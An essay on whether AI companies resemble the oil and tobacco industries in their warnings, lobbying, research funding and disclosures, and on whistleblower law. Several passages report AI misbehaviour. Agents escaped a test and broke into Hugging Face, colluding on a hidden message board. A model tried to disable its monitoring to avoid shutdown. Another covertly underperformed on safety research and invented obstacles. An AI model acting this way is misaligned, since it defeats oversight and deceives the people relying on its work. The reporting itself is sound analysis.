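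Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings serve the same purpose as promoting doubt. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Then Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement and praising the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control their creations. He does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked.

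The dates are evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to avoid regulation. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016. The final AI Act also placed extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, so if warning of the danger was a strategy for avoiding regulation, it worked poorly there.

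Many of the richest technology companies have played down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. These statements would be hard to explain if talk of extinction were simply good for business. Sam Altman also became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct".

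Executives who play down the risk look more like the oil companies, but nothing in these remarks contradicts any known finding by their own staff. There is a closer resemblance in social media, another part of the same industry. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2026, experts defending Meta and YouTube in court against claims that their products are addictive argued that the evidence was too weak.

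The diversion argument can hold even if everyone is sincere, because sincere warnings can also draw attention away from other concerns. But it needs evidence that politicians neglected present harms because of the warnings. Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events but does not show that one caused the next.

Much of the public doubt about AI risk now comes from people who distrust the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Some users of the social network Bluesky called the attack a marketing stunt. *A big week for AI denialism*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, compares them to people who say climate scientists are only in it for the money. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that law enforcement got involved and that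 OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days. A company gains little by advertising that. But years of warnings from people with something to sell have probably made real incidents easier to dismiss.

### Promising to be careful later

A company can also admit a danger and put off acting on it. In February 2023 OpenAI published a plan for handling AI as capable as humans. The blogger Scott Alexander compared it to an imaginary pledge from ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". He suggested that an environmentalist might admire the wording and then ask why the company planned to keep selling oil until then.

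Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, found the promise more believable from OpenAI. Every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI might be fairly harmless up to some level of capability and very dangerous beyond it. He also set out reasons why a sincere company might hurry now:

- A careful developer with a lead can spend it later, when a delay would give safety researchers more dangerous systems to study.
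- If researchers find the efficient methods early, further progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and visible. An AI could not then leap ahead by finding a cheap shortcut.
- An early, limited accident might frighten governments into acting while there is still time.

He doubted all of this. Rivals had matched OpenAI's products within months, so moving fast had not given it a lasting lead. The safety researchers he talked to already had more than enough to study. The plan also required companies to start behaving responsibly just when the stakes and profits were highest. He thought a promise would mean more if it named the event that would trigger it, as it would if ExxonMobil legally committed to changing course when warming passed 1.5°C.

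OpenAI later adopted something similar, but without the legal force. Its safety framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is much weaker because OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level. Some safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack met the definition. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked, but it told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review.

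### What the companies lobby for

*Artificial Guarantees*, a list by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, compares executives' warnings with their lobbying. It contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing regimes with its lobbying against the testing that California proposed, and OpenAI's professed support for regulation with its efforts to weaken the EU's rules. These positions do not always conflict, since a company can want audits and still dislike one bill's version of them. The companies' own letters explain their positions more fully.

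OpenAI's record fits the charge fairly well. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which Time magazine published the following year, the company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models. Yet in August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, to oppose the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it.

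In the letter, Kwon disputed who should regulate AI and at what cost, not whether AI is dangerous. This is closer to Mobil's warnings about the cost of the Kyoto agreement than to ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science". Kwon's preference for federal law would be more convincing if Congress had passed one. Large AI companies were lobbying in 2025 for federal protection from state and local rules, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. Without a strong federal law to replace the state rules, such protection would leave little regulation.

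Anthropic's record is more mixed. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to amend SB 1047 to prevent the state from enforcing it until harm had occurred, so ControlAI is right that Anthropic lobbied for penalties to apply only after a catastrophe. After Wiener amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had until then mainly pushed for transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data on jobs, and conceded that these were "not enough".

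Lobbying records show how much AI companies spend to influence policy, but not always what they want. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, in filings that list subjects and bills but need not state a position. Campaign donations show positions more clearly. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, so AI money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm campaign.

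Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to the pattern in *Merchants of Doubt*. Martin Casado, a partner there, argued in 2024 that new rules should wait until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The firm then helped pay for a campaign against strict rules. Unlike the tobacco companies, which worked through scientists who looked independent, Casado wrote under the firm's name.

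In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. This accusation is almost the reverse of the one against the oil companies, which campaigned to prevent regulation.

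Anthropic may have a commercial interest in regulation, because rules that hold every company in place can benefit the leader. Writing about Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has also lobbied for restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own, though Amodei denies wanting a general ban. But the November proposals would also bind Anthropic and let officials stop its most valuable work. The details of any bill will be more informative than Amodei's motives, particularly whether smaller rivals could afford to comply and whether the people who judge the tests are independent of the companies.

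### Industry money in AI research

The tobacco industry's council is why funding ties worry people even when no researcher has been caught cheating. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of those whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards from large technology companies, and 84% had some financial tie to them, including past jobs and student fellowships. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose financial ties were known, 32 had at least one.

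These percentages leave out many professors whose websites gave too little information. Across all 267 professors in the sample, 47% had a known tie, so the data do not establish Casper and colleagues' claim that the "large majority" of computer science academics have taken the companies' money or worked for them. The four elite universities may also not be typical of others, and an internship ten years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant.

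The companies' share of published research is smaller. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, though the true share could be higher because the count relies on what authors disclosed. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% reached the study's threshold for high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none. Company funding may itself bring papers more attention, or companies may pick strong researchers and give them better computers. Citation counts can't show which explanation is right or whether the findings favour the funder.

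Company funding can distort a research field without fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company supports honest scientists whose existing views suit it. Those scientists publish more and rise faster, so opinion in the field shifts toward the company's view without anyone changing their mind. Companies can also pay for sound research on causes of a harm other than their products, as Coca-Cola did with studies of exercise and obesity.

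Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' evidence on technology concerns social media. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they reported benefits to users' well-being. Later work with academics on the 2020 election used a stricter one. An apparent 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under the stricter threshold but would have been under the lenient one. This is suggestive, but the election researchers were testing many outcomes at once, and a stricter threshold is normal in that case. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are also wrong to say that Exxon chose not to disclose its climate findings, since its scientists published them in journals.

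None of this shows that AI companies fund research to spread doubt. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. Historians know why tobacco companies paid for science because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal documents. When Abdalla and Abdalla wrote in 2021, no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release similar documents about their research grants.

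## What AI companies know internally, and the case for protecting whistleblowers

Outsiders learn what AI companies privately think of the danger mainly from what the companies publish and what their staff leak.

### What an internal risk assessment contains

Before an AI company releases a powerful model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives people or resists control. They also try to get around its safeguards. Managers then compare the results with the limits in the company's safety framework and decide whether to release the model. These tests and judgements make up the internal risk assessment.

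Companies usually publish a summary, called a system card, with the model, and some of these cards include unflattering results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes one from OpenAI's card for o1. The model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5% of tests that indicated it would be shut down if it pursued its goal.

Outsiders can test the released model, but they usually cannot see the tests the company left out of the card, the earlier versions it tested, the models it uses only internally, or staff objections to the decision. They also can't tell how hard the testers tried, which matters because a model may fail a dangerous task only because nobody prompted it well. The California report cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about the steps taken to reduce them.

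California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). But late amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state receives only confidential summaries of these assessments. This gap is significant because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

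### Evidence of concealment

The best-documented case is OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

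Sam Altman replied that he had not known about the equity clause, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but the documents show that the company had this power over people who might criticise it. They don't identify any particular danger that former staff were keeping quiet about.

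In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized how the company described its own safety history. In an account of its approach to safety, OpenAI had presented its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a product of outdated assumptions. Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that the company had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, much as it now recommends. He suspected OpenAI of preparing to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

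Brundage's criticism is poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything, because he was disputing the interpretation of a public event and praised most of the post. The standard of proof he feared does, however, resemble the oil companies' demands for certainty.

The complaint about OpenAI's economic research is closer to the Exxon case. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that two members of the research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should address hard subjects but, as the leading developer, also had to build solutions. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded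 the scope of their work. The allegation is serious, but it rests on Cunningham's message and anonymous sources, which are much weaker evidence than a suppressed paper would be.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had obtained memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. According to Tech Brew, one memo listed "Lying" first among Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the article described the papers as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

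These documents are real, but they largely contain the opinions of two colleagues who fell out with Altman and now run rival companies. The most useful detail concerns OpenAI's public pledge in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The New Yorker reported that the team got only 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Six people familiar with the team had already told Fortune in 2024 that the company never kept the pledge.

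Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI safety work and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". This general answer doesn't rebut the figures. If they are right, OpenAI misled the public about how much it was doing to make AI safe. But OpenAI would have broken a promise about effort, whereas ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science" misstated what scientists had found.

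### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has also disclosed information it had commercial reasons to withhold. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

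Postponing a product is expensive, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a speech about extinction. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose what Jain would say about them.

In November the company published a more detailed and more embarrassing paper, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as AI capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, without disclosing that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, performed almost equally well on both.

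OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. Here too the company decided what to release, but few outsiders could have noticed the problem, and a company that wanted to hide it could have said nothing. Still, Exxon's scientists also published unwelcome findings, and one candid technical report does not guarantee that a company's advertising and lobbying will be equally candid.

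In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, copies of the AI that were supposed to be working on their own tasks in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, although early accounts had suggested they were trying to steal the answers.

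METR reached its own conclusions, but the agents ran in OpenAI's test, so METR almost certainly needed the company's cooperation to see what the agents had written and done. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack. Discovery may show whether METR missed anything important.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much these audits reveal will depend on how much time and access the auditors get, whether the developer pays them, and whether it can restrict what they publish. The California report raised the same points about outside testers.

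### From Exxon's files to a right to warn

The argument for whistleblower protection starts from how long the oil documents took to reach the public. In 1982, Roger Cohen described the scientific consensus in a letter to Exxon's headquarters. The letter became public in 2015. Martin Hoffert, the consultant who helped build Exxon's climate models, did not testify to a House subcommittee until October 2019, when he said that Exxon had publicly promoted "views that its own scientists knew were wrong".

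Ordinary whistleblower law would have been little help to him. Much of it protects people who report illegal acts, and selling oil was legal. AI staff have the same difficulty, because few laws forbid building a dangerous model. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in June 2024 in their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

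- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed

The California report cites this letter and suggests that lawmakers protect people who report risks in good faith when no law has been broken. Its oil example goes back to a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. The report uses that example only to argue for independent risk assessment, and its later discussion of whistleblowers does not rely on Exxon.

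The report also wrongly treats 63 to 83%, the share of the company's projections that passed a test, as an accuracy rate. The error only slightly weakens its recommendation, because independent assessment would be useful even if the companies' forecasts had been mediocre.

### What the laws cover

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, but only risk staff when the danger is lawful | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, including contractors |
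| Which lawful dangers count | Catastrophic risks only | A "substantial and specific danger" that the company fails to address | None as such |
| Who may receive a report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Employers and authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed | In force, with AI Act breaches added from August 2026 |

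SB 53 protects any employee whose contract falls under California law when they report a breach of the act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If a danger breaks no law, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who belongs to this group. Such a danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

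The late amendments also removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The final version would not have protected Hoffert, who was a consultant.

The act does require companies to set up an anonymous reporting process. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to directors and officers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A director or officer accused in a report does not receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This process could work well in a company whose board wants to know about problems, but it would help less where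 the directors already know and have decided to carry on.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would have covered Hoffert, including his testimony to Congress. It would protect a person who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let someone steal an advanced model. A worker who wins a case would get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

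The bill also adopts rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These rules could matter in disputes like the one over a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026. She had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the rules would at least require OpenAI to support its explanation.

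Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page showed no further progress by June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protection for contractors, but the original bill already covered them. The amendment was still a proposal in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

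The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of specified EU laws, including the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks none of those laws. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a grave danger may well be breaking the law. The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists journalists among the people who may receive a protected report.

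### Would such a law have changed anything at Exxon?

A law protecting whistleblowers from retaliation probably would not have helped Exxon's scientists much, at least in the early 1980s. The company let them publish, and there is no well-known case of it punishing one of them for a climate warning.

Whistleblower protection might have been more useful in the 1990s, once Exxon's public statements no longer matched what its scientists wrote. Journal readers could see the science but not what the company's experts thought of its pamphlets. Haroon Kheshgi, for example, had contributed to the IPCC chapter that the advertorial "Unsettled Science" disputed, and could have told Congress that the advertorial was misleading.

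Even Grassley's bill might not have protected him. A misleading advertisement is different from a failure to respond to a danger, and climate change may have been too slow a danger to qualify. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But in the 2010 case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it would come and how serious it was. Exxon could easily have argued that harm predicted for 2075 was too distant. AI employees who fear the loss of control over a future model could face the same objection.

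An insider's testimony would have made it harder for Exxon to call the human effect on climate an "unproven theory". It would probably not have changed the Senate's vote before Kyoto, since the senators' stated objections were not about the science.

The argument for protecting whistleblowers is stronger for AI than for oil. Any university with a suitable computer could model the climate, and many did. But only an AI company and the people it gives access to can examine its unreleased models, so its staff may be the only people who know about a problem.

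### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

Companies have legitimate secrets, and a law that let employees publish whatever worried them would put those secrets at risk. The American proposals mostly avoid this by protecting reports to managers and officials. The California report argues that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to a government that keeps it secure. That is reasonable as long as the government can keep the information secure.

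Some information is too dangerous to publish. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld the methods. Leaking those methods to a newspaper could have helped criminals, but an employee who took a concern to the government would have done what the companies themselves did. The security objection therefore supports restricting who receives a report, but it is a poor reason to deny protection to the employee who makes it.

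False alarms are harder to deal with, because experts often disagree about AI risk and a sincere employee may be wrong. Many academics thought OpenAI itself had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 in 2019. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill require reasonable grounds, and neither obliges officials to act on a report, so an honest mistake mainly takes up investigators' time. It could still take up a lot of time if the agency has few people who understand the technology. Three bills before Congress would create a specialist AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose staff could be better qualified to assess such reports.

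### Making companies write the danger down

Whistleblowers are more persuasive when they can point to a document. Casper and colleagues argue that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from producing such documents. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a hazard and the product later injures someone, the victim's lawyer can obtain the email as evidence that the company knew. They quote legal guidance from 2016 that warns businesses about such emails. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, in which internal documents counted against Ford.

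Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to assess risks, record how they reduced them, and give the full record to the authorities and an edited version to the public. Courts could then compare one company's record with its rivals'. A developer could no longer protect itself by writing nothing, and a good record might help its defence. They expect this to push companies towards better safety practices.

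This incentive is real, but the evidence offered for it is legal advice and court cases, which don't show how often staff keep quiet. Lawyers could also write compulsory reports cautiously, with other lawyers in mind. SB 53's quarterly summaries for directors will be an early test of whether required reports contain anything frank.

Exxon doesn't fit the theory well, because its staff wrote candidly about climate change for years when no law required it. But they wrote before anyone had sued an oil company over the climate. Massachusetts has since put a 1988 Exxon memo before a court, which gives lawyers at AI companies good reason to tell worried engineers to raise concerns by phone instead of in writing.
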